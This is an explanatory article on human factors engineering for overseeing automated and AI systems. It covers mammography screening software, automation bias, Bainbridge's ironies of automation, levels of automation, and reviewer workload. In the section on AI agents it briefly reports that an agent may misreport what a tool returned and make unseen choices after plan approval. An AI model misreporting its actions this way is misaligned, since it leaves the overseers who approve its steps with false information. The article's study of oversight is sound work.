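# Human factors engineering for AI and algorithmic systems: how people supervise, correct and take over from automation under pressure

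## What human factors engineering is and what it asks of an algorithmic system

Human factors engineering is the design of equipment, tasks and organisations around what people can perceive, remember, decide and do in real working conditions. The field developed around aircraft and industrial plant, where engineers repeatedly faced the problem that a person who mostly watches an automatic system has to step in when it fails. AI and other algorithmic systems now put many more people in that position, checking outputs, approving actions or waiting to take over. Breast cancer screening is a good example because screening programmes count their results.

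### A radiologist and a marked scan

In Germany, two radiologists independently read every woman's screening mammograms, and most of the images show no cancer. From July 2021 to February 2023, radiologists at 12 sites could choose to read them in a viewer with AI software from the company Vara. The software tagged more than half of all examinations "normal" in the worklist, before anyone had opened them. It scored a small group as highly suspicious, but showed nothing on these until the radiologist had entered a verdict. If the radiologist entered "unsuspicious", an alert appeared with the suspect region outlined, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that this alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted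 it in 1,077, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged normal.

An operator is anyone who uses, monitors or can take over from an automated system while it runs. The radiologist here is a reviewer, an operator whose task is to accept, reject or correct individual outputs. A decision by the radiologist or the software can be a hit (flagging a real cancer), a miss (overlooking one) or a false alarm (flagging a healthy breast). The software missed the 20 cancers, and the radiologists flagged them.

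Algorithms and people both routinely miss things and raise false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compares Google's mammography system with the first human reader on 115,973 British mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. Out of 100 women with cancer, the software flagged about 54 and the human reader about 44. Out of 1,000 women without cancer, the software wrongly flagged about 57 and the human reader about 48.

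Pairing a person with an algorithmic system creates errors that neither would make alone. One is the omission error, in which the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten experienced British readers interpret 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with it. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. The test was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI mistakes, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic.

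A commission error is following a wrong output when other evidence contradicts it. The readers in that experiment did not show this pattern. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they raised fewer false alarms with the AI than without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did so when the screen showed three false AI marks. Perhaps the low scores attached to those marks reassured them. But commission errors do occur with other kinds of advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw a suggested diagnostic category for each mammogram. Very experienced readers rated 82% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and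 46% when it was wrong. Both kinds of error come under automation bias, the tendency to use a system's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself.

Eye tracking hints at the mechanism. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) that when 12 radiologists had AI marks, they looked longer at the lesions, covered less of the rest of the breast, and were more accurate overall. The same shift of attention could plausibly hurt accuracy when the software hasn't marked the area containing the cancer.

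### Designing for the person who is there

In a 1991 definition reproduced in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Other Definitions of HF E*, Alphonse Chapanis distinguished human factors from human factors engineering. Human factors is a body of knowledge about human abilities and limits. Human factors engineering applies that knowledge to tools, machines, tasks, jobs and environments for "safe, comfortable, and effective human use". According to a road engineering definition on the same page, engineers can design the road and the vehicle, but "they cannot design the road user".

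Human-centred design is the corresponding way to run a project. The international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), describes it as making interactive systems more usable by focusing on their use and applying human factors knowledge. In this standard, usability is always relative to specified users, goals and context, and the context includes the social and organisational surroundings as well as the equipment. Nobody can therefore certify screening software as usable in general, since it may suit the readers and workflow at one clinic but fail at another.

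Human factors engineering became a formal discipline after the Second World War, according to IEEE's *Ergonomics*. Its specialists went on to study flight decks and process control, while researchers in human-computer interaction worked largely separately on how people use computers. Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* argues that designers of AI assistants now need both traditions and draws most of its warnings from aviation.

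Human factors engineers usually ask what in the design made a mistake likely. William Hyman proposed the term "use error" in 1995 to replace "user error", which blamed the person rather than the equipment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) definition, reproduced in ACRP's *Device Use Error*, describes a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. Device failure must not be the sole cause, and the result must be at least potentially harmful. If a radiologist misses a cancer because the software did not mark it, that fits the definition. It is then natural to examine the software's threshold, the display and the time allowed for reading, as well as the radiologist. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel would drop the word "error" altogether. In his view, everyday variation in how people work usually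 makes things go right and occasionally makes them go wrong.

Manufacturers have to watch people use a device to learn most of this. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) warns that many use errors are impossible to anticipate until someone observes simulated use. Human factors specialists distinguish work as designers imagine it from work as people do it, and the two differed in the German screening study. Its designers expected radiologists to pick a viewer and read in it, but some read all the "normal" scans in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest.

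They had sensible reasons. Suspicious cases go to a conference of several radiologists, and annotations made in one viewer did not display properly in another. For part of the study, the AI viewer also lacked synchronised zoom, which helps with difficult cases by enlarging all four images at once. But the alert worked only in the AI viewer, so these readers went without it on the scans most likely to need it. Eisemann and colleagues learned of the habit from feedback sessions and had to rewrite their statistical analysis. Kristina Lång, who led a large Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that getting started is in principle just a matter of integrating software into existing IT systems. The German experience suggests that how the software is integrated can determine whether the alert works at all.

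Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. A radiologist can see a "normal" tag (perception) without knowing that the manufacturer set the threshold so that about 60% of scans would fall below it (understanding), or which cancers such a threshold tends to miss (anticipation). Pilots can lose situation awareness suddenly. On China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985, the crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, the pilot became disoriented, and the Boeing 747 plunged 30,000 feet.

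Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention, memory and time. Automation can increase or reduce it. Radiologists in the German study spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert. In the British experiment, cases with four or more AI marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

### In, on and over the loop

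How much this matters depends on the person's role in the decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify that role by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if no output takes effect without their contribution, and on the loop if the system proceeds by default but they can stop or change what it does. A mandatory sign-off puts someone in the loop, even if they sign mechanically, while a ten-second veto window puts them on the loop. Baum and Laux think the step from approval to veto is a change in kind, which scales of automation tend to hide by treating it as one more increment.

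People often add a third position, over the loop, for someone who sets goals and limits in advance and reviews aggregate results afterwards. Baum and Laux instead count this work as on the loop, and divide it into reviewing past decisions periodically and setting boundaries beforehand. A person in this position can change how the system treats future cases, but not the case it is deciding now.

One person can be in, on and over the loop at the same time. A driver may have to confirm each lane change (in the loop), may be able to override the car's choice of route (on the loop), and may adjust how sensitive the emergency brake is (over the loop), since no human could intervene in the braking itself.

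Screening programmes are already moving people between these positions. In the Swedish trial, known as MASAI, the software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and all the others to one, so most women's scans had one human reader instead of two. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would happen if the software closed every "normal" case without a radiologist. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than with unaided readers, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything, and fewer healthy women would have come back for further tests. By reading the "normal" scans, radiologists found 20 additional cancers in 154,891 examinations, or roughly one in 7,700, so checking these scans rarely adds a detection.

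### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of job four decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, and her argument is still the usual starting point for work on human supervision of machines.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" begins with the designer, who sees the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so tries to replace the operator with automation. But designers make errors too, and those errors are a major source of operating problems. More importantly, the designer cannot automate everything. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, often with little thought given to supporting them.

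Most of the remaining work is monitoring. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers may require a written log to make operators pay attention, but people can write down numbers without taking in what they are. Bainbridge saw a worse problem in asking operators to judge whether the automatic system is working properly when the company installed it because it does the job better than they do. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

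Meanwhile, the operator's manual skill fades without practice, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. The knowledge needed for diagnosis fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they build such knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Operators also lose their feel for the current state of the process. Those who controlled a plant manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get it.

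When something breaks, the operator must take over a process that is already behaving abnormally, with rusty skills, little knowledge of how it reached this state and not much time. Doing this well calls for someone more skilled and less burdened than average. This leads to her last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Operators seem to have felt the problem themselves. At one plant she knew of, they switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were present.

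The paper is a short analytical argument that draws on other people's studies and some anecdote, and it does not show that automation makes things worse overall. One study Bainbridge cites found that people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Her argument also fits some AI systems better than others. Her points about monitoring and lost practice apply fairly directly to radiology, while her point about sudden takeover applies much more to a driver or a pilot. A mammogram does not change while the radiologist reads it, so the radiologist has no runaway process to stabilise and can take another minute. Bainbridge herself thought people were impressive problem solvers when free of time pressure.

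### What human oversight is for

If the leftover job is this hard, an organisation needs to be clear about what it wants from the person doing it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate work by people to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. "Deliberate" means that someone has assigned the role and trained a person for it. The oversight is only nominal if that person lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change outcomes.

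The framework, which comes with a documentation template, separates a task from the oversight of that task. For software that looks for bleeding in head scans, the task layer contains the diagnosis, the software, the emergency doctors and radiologists who use it, and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for drift in the software's performance, the tools they use and the hours the hospital gives them. A radiologist who corrects the software on a single patient works in both layers. Baum and Laux, two of the framework's twenty authors, regard that as a hazard because someone who helps to produce a decision is badly placed to judge it from outside. They suggest adding a second overseer at a higher level, or having the system show where the radiologist's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

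Gaube and colleagues give oversight three possible aims, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. To do this safely, the person needs enough situation awareness. The second is error detection, in which the person recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it. This requires errors that can be detected and an intervention that works. The third is synergy, in which the person and the system together perform better than either could alone. This requires people to leave good outputs unchanged as well as correct bad ones.

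To support a claim of synergy, a study must compare people and software working together with the software alone, and screening studies often omit this comparison. The German study compared radiologists using the software with radiologists working without it. MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by two unaided radiologists. In the AI-supported group, 82 cancers emerged between screening rounds, against 93 in the other group, with 44% less reading work. Both results favour using the software. But neither study tested the software reading every scan by itself, so neither can show that radiologists with the software do better than the software alone.

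## How work is divided between the person and the machine

In the plants Bainbridge described, operators got whatever tasks the designer had failed to automate. Function allocation is a more deliberate approach. Engineers list the functions a system has to perform, then decide which should go to people and which to machines.

### Fitts's list and the ten levels

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951) set out an approach to dividing air traffic control work between people and machines. Its comparison of the two is called the Fitts list, after the report's editor, the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines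 are better at working quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once.

Some abilities on the human side of the Fitts list no longer belong there, as the mammography results show for recognising patterns. Any such list depends on what machines can do when it is written. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), a similar list, rates tasks by what publicly available AI agents could technically do in October 2026, regardless of what employers do or the law allows. Its four-step scale runs from "no meaningful role" to "full delegation".

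The approach also needs a lot of data on how well people perform each function in each setting. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that anyone will collect it. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they quote a 1985 judgment that "such data do not now exist, and they probably never will."

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale. In its usual form, it has ten levels:

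1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if they ask.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it "decides" to.
10. It chooses and acts without regard to the person.

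Baum and Laux's change in kind, from approval to veto, falls between levels 5 and 6.

The scale mostly describes who decides, but a lot of automation acts before anyone makes a decision. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level of automation at each stage. Researchers combine level and stage in the term "degree of automation", which rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages.

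*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) describes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that automation and human control are two separate dimensions, so more automation need not mean less human involvement. A phone camera, for instance, sets focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer has full control over what to photograph and when. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) likewise treats the allocation of work, the degree of automation and human control as separate.

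### One hospital ward, four stages

Suppose a hospital installs software to identify patients who are getting worse. At first it only gathers information, collecting heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and blood results from several systems and putting the patients with the most abnormal readings at the top of a screen. The doctor still does all the interpretation, which requires knowing how old each reading is and where it came from, since a loose finger sensor and a failing lung can both produce a low oxygen reading. The doctor also has to look beyond the screen, because a patient who has suddenly become confused may have normal readings.

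The hospital then adds analysis by giving each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of needing intensive care within a day. The doctor now has to know exactly what the score predicts. If the developers trained the model on past transfers to intensive care, it may give a low score to a dying patient who has chosen to stay on the ward, because such patients rarely go to intensive care. The score also doesn't identify the cause, so the doctor still has to examine the patient, work out whether the problem is an infection, a bleed or a clot, and choose a treatment.

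With the next upgrade, the software recommends fluids and antibiotics for a suspected infection. The doctor only has to accept, change or reject the recommendation, but to do that well they need everything they needed before, plus the reasons against this particular treatment. Extra fluid can harm a patient with heart failure, for example, and the heart scan may be in another hospital's records. It also helps if the doctor has some idea of what they would have done without the recommendation. The designer can make this easier by listing several treatments with their drawbacks, or harder by showing only one.

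Finally, the software orders the treatment. At a low level of automation, it drafts the order and waits for a signature. At a higher level, it sends the order after ten minutes unless someone cancels it. The doctor must know that the order exists, when the drug will reach the patient, how to stop it, and whether a colleague has already given a dose by hand. Someone must also watch the patient's response, which may be the first sign that the analysis was wrong.

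Over the four stages, the doctor has less and less to do but needs more knowledge to catch a mistake. A hospital could also automate in a different sequence. It could let software make the diagnosis and leave treatment entirely to the doctor, or let the doctor make the diagnosis and have software order the standard treatment.

### What happens as automation increases

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tried to measure the overall effect in a 2014 meta-analysis. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as process control, flying and air traffic control. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers used rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated, then ranked the results, treating them as tied where the original experimenters had found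 no statistically significant difference. They measured how closely the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1, and averaged it across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
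| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

People performed better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it failed and they had to do the task by hand. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence that working automation improves performance is much stronger than the evidence for the other effects. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. Situation awareness fell in five, rose in two and showed no effect in four. The ranking method doesn't measure the size of the effects, so a hospital can't use a tau of −0.34 to estimate how many more mistakes to expect.

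Onnasch and her colleagues found no safe medium degree of automation, although some earlier researchers had recommended one as the best compromise. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, but the risk appeared to jump when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. On the hospital ward, this is the step from the risk score to the recommended treatment. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with manual performance after a breakdown. Onnasch's team thinks people who choose actions for themselves keep a better grasp of the situation and so are readier to continue alone.

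The explanation is plausible, but very little evidence supports a figure as extreme as −0.90. At most three of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and the researchers looked for the boundary only after seeing the overall results. They also found no sign that clearer displays softened the trade-off, though with so few experiments they could easily have missed an effect. In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens nonetheless proposed transparency, meaning displays that help people understand the automation, as a way to reduce the harm.

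### The dispute over control rooms

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) looked separately at the other four, which used military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots. More automation improved routine performance in one of these, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found an effect. They concluded that the lumberjack effect might hold for tasks a student can learn in a few hours, but that designers of complex systems had little reason to rely on it.

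*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. Eight crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. During the test, a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to work out that they could close off the line with a second valve. The experimenters then introduced further faults that made the stuck valve matter again.

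Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers saw no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. However, crews with more automation reported more trouble staying in the loop and poorer cooperation with the system, according to *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), the slides that first presented the results.

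Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied the same year with five criticisms in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation). The most important is that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support system breaks down or gives bad advice, but in this study the valve failed and the support system did not. A better support system might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.

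They also objected to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Their other complaints were that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, that the experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the crews' own ratings.

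Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios, which gave them a good chance of detecting an effect, and again found none on response time or task performance. They also noted that the meta-analysis had itself included some very indirect measures of situation awareness. They later explained that the support system could not move to the next step while the valve was stuck, so the crew did lose some of the system's help.

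The extra data largely answer the complaint about sample size, but the central criticism still seems right. A support system that visibly stalls is a much milder test than one that presents a wrong step as correct, and the experiment didn't include the second kind of failure. It shows that these crews coped with a plant fault as well with more automation as with less, which is useful to know but answers a different question from the one Onnasch and her colleagues asked.

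The benefit of automation in routine operation looks solid. Worse performance after a breakdown is reasonably well supported for simple laboratory tasks, but nobody in this exchange has shown whether it also occurs with experienced crews in realistic conditions. Wickens and colleagues call this an open question, although they note that aviation accident reports often cite lost situation awareness as a possible cause. Accident reports cannot settle the question because they leave out flights on which a crew with the same automation recovered. It is sensible for designers to be careful at the step from analysis to recommendation and to test with real users there, but the evidence is too thin to make this a rule.

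It is also unclear whether anyone can say how automated a real workplace is. In a reanalysis of a 1998 simulator study, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to work out the level of automation in six realistic scenarios from records of which automatic devices had run and for how long. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification. They also describe several airlines that wrote policies around a fixed scale of automation levels and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations cannot be ranked from less to more automated.

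### Are people and machines interchangeable?

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) make a more basic criticism of the idea of allocation itself. They trace it to a habit of describing people as machine components, and rather poor ones, quoting Fitts on "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine". If both are components, an engineer can swap one for the other and expect the rest of the system to work as before. Hollnagel and Dekker call this the substitution principle and argue that it works only when the parts do not interact, which is rarely true of a person and the machine they are using.

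One hospital introduced a new computer system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Before each operation, staff had to plug in the cables, label every channel, zero the sensors and arrange the display so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to rebuild it every time. A list drawn up beforehand to divide functions between staff and the machine would probably have assigned "display blood pressure" to the machine and left out this setup work.

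Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that the variability of human performance is an "indispensable asset". Designers can never fully anticipate working conditions, so systems function because people adjust their work to fill the gaps. Training, procedures and automation that try to remove this variability make the gaps harder to fill. Their starkest example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, did not tell pilots it existed, and insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no extra training. Nobody had equipped the pilots in the two fatal crashes to improvise in the situation they faced.

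The argument for giving people room to adapt is persuasive, but it gives designers little help in telling good adaptations from bad ones. When German radiologists switched viewers to get their zoom and annotations back, they filled a gap in the design but lost the alert for missed cancers. Hollnagel and Dekker want to keep variability "within acceptable limits" and suggest asking workers what gets in their way, but they do not say how to set the limits.

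Their criticism also applies less well to the four-stage scheme than to the Fitts list. Onnasch and her colleagues measured how people's performance changes when a machine takes over part of their work, and the lumberjack effect would not exist if people and machines were interchangeable.

### Agents that plan and act over many steps

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses which tools to use. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) point out in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that generative AI automates all four stages at once. An agent also repeats them. A coding agent fixing a bug chooses which files to read, forms a diagnosis, selects a change and edits the code. It then runs a test, reads the result and starts again, perhaps dozens of times before the developer looks.

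The scheme is therefore more useful when applied to one kind of action at a time, and it makes little sense to ask for an agent's overall level of automation. A developer might let the agent read any file, require approval before it deletes one, and block it from customer records. The scheme also shows that one stage can depend on another. When a person reviews the agent's proposed fix, most of the evidence on the screen is material the agent selected, so the proposal may look reasonable even if the agent never opened the relevant file.

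Most recent scales for agents describe the person's role instead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, in which the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It illustrates them with a request for research on the economic impact of generative AI. An operator, in a narrower sense than usual, does the planning and calls on the agent for help, such as suggesting search terms and summarising reports. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, divides the work with it and can take over any part. A consultant can comment, pause the work and ask for changes, but may have no way to take control directly.

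Because the underlying model and tools are the same at every level, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction and also has five levels. At the fourth, people set goals and limits in advance and no longer supervise individual steps, even when some actions may be irreversible. In the previous section's terms, they have moved from in the loop to over the loop.

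The new scales do not share a vocabulary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses "consultant" for an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, while Feng and colleagues use the word for the person. A company that announces a "consultant-level" agent could therefore mean either of two quite different arrangements.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the more serious criticism that such scales name the person's role but leave out what it demands. An approver has to keep track of the agent's goal, its plan, what it has done and what state it has left things in, and then judge the next step as an expert would. Meanwhile, the agent produces intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. It may also misreport what a tool returned, leaving the approver with false information.

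Developers cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would go on to do. Approving a plan gives the developer only partial control over the agent's actions, because the agent writes the plan before it has gathered most of its information. It then makes many further choices as results come in, and the developer may never see them.

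It is unknown whether agents produce a lumberjack effect. Pak and colleagues think the older findings may not apply to agents, because researchers established them "exclusively in trained operators working within bounded domains". The claim about trained operators is hard to reconcile with the 2014 meta-analysis, since most of its participants were students with a little practice. In this respect, they are fairly similar to the general public using AI. The bounded domains are a better reason for doubt. The students practised before the experiment and had a few well-defined tasks, usually two or three at once. Someone who asks an agent for a legal contract or a market analysis may never have produced one, and would have no manual performance to return to.

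## What workload, time pressure and fatigue do to judgement

However an organisation divides work between people and machines, the people need enough time and attention for their share. A shortage of time is the easiest problem to spot in advance, because finding it takes only simple arithmetic.

### How many cases one reviewer can check

The load on a team of reviewers is the time its cases need divided by the time the reviewers have:

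load = (cases per hour × minutes per case) ÷ (60 × number of reviewers)

Suppose one reviewer receives 40 cases an hour and a proper check takes two minutes. That is 80 minutes of work for every 60 available, a load of 1.33. To get through every case, the reviewer can spend at most 90 seconds on each, even without pausing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, applies the same condition to whole institutions. When the load exceeds 1, either some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a shallower check. Hiring and training add capacity, but AI can increase the number of outputs much faster.

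A load below 1 can still mean long delays. Cases arrive in bunches and some take longer than others, and a reviewer can't save up the idle minutes of a quiet spell for a busy one. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to this problem:

average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × average time per case

Here v measures how much the time per case varies (its variance divided by the square of its average). It is 0 if every case takes equally long and 1 if the standard deviation equals the average. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and join a single queue. For one reviewer who needs two minutes per case on average, with v equal to 1, it gives these waits:

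| Cases per hour | Load | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.50 | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 0.80 | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 0.90 | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 0.97 | 58 minutes |

At 24 cases an hour, the reviewer is idle for 12 minutes in every hour, yet cases already wait four times as long as they take to check. Five more cases an hour raise the wait to nearly an hour. Cutting the time per case to 90 seconds would not be enough for the reviewer with 40 cases an hour, because the load would be exactly 1 and the queue would keep growing. A load of 0.8 would require 72 seconds per case.

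AI assistance can make jobs wait longer even when it shortens the average job. Suppose one worker gets four jobs an hour, each of which takes exactly ten minutes by hand. With AI drafts, checking takes two minutes, but one job in 20 contains an error that slips through and later takes 100 minutes to repair. The average job now takes seven minutes instead of ten, but the average wait rises from 10 minutes to about 33 because other jobs are held up by the occasional long repair. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge.

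Bartolucci and Vivo also calculated how a reviewer should work to minimise the total harm from errors and delay. Every minute spent on one draft makes all the others wait, so as the queue grows, the reviewer should let more low-risk drafts through unchecked and spend less time even on the risky ones. This is a mathematical result, and they did not test whether real reviewers behave this way.

### Speed, accuracy and a narrower search

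Experiments show people cutting back in similar ways. In 1988, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson gave people less and less time to choose between gambles. People first sped up, then looked at only part of the information, and under the tightest limits switched to simpler ways of choosing. At work, this might mean skipping a second look at a patient's records or putting off a log entry until the end of the shift. These shortcuts save time immediately and usually do no harm, but occasionally a skipped check would have caught a problem.

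*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) directly measured how time pressure narrows visual search. In the experiment, 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with either five or ten seconds per bag. They uncovered each image piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it they had searched. Accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five. Most of the difference came from missed weapons, but some of these may have been bags on which time ran out, because the experiment treated no answer as "no weapon".

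Participants given five seconds instead of ten searched faster, but on bags without a weapon they covered less of the image before giving up. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With five seconds, people were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter, while with ten they did equally well wherever it was. Narrowing attention is therefore partly sensible, because it directs a limited search to the most likely place. The danger is that people miss unusual cases, which are often the reason for having a human check.

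### Working against the clock with an AI's advice

There is reasonably good evidence that people rely on an AI more when they are in a hurry, but the evidence that they therefore accept more of its mistakes is much more mixed.

The clearest support comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023). Participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an adequate but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with one that turned red after 60 seconds on a puzzle. Some saw the AI's recommendation straight away, and others saw it only after giving their own answer.

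When the AI's recommendation was shown first, people under time pressure followed 59% of its inferior or wrong choices, compared with 41% for people without a timer. When people answered before seeing the recommendation, the figures were 44% and 36%. But the extra reliance did little harm overall. With the recommendation shown first, time pressure lowered average scores, which included half marks for an adequate medicine, only from 0.77 to 0.74. Without AI, scores fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Following the AI made people somewhat less accurate when its recommendations were bad, but it saved time and helped when they were good.

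In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the same team switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked with the timer on, they kept up much the same fast pace after it disappeared. If that carries over to workplaces, a rush could affect the quality of checking in the quieter period that follows, though an experiment this short can't show how long the habit lasts.

Professionals also gave an AI more weight when they were short of time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They did this once alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimates, and half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. In a statistical model of their final answers, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it.

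Even so, bad advice led them to abandon a correct judgement equally often in both conditions, in 19 of 280 estimates each. A judgement counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for DNA sequencing. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under the countdown and 19 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, that difference could be chance.

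Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested 129 members of the public. Participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they were the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system and could change their answer. They changed it on 17.7% of pairs after two seconds of viewing and 14.8% after ten. This may not mean that time pressure made them more willing to defer, since their first answers were less accurate after a short look and so differed from the system's more often.

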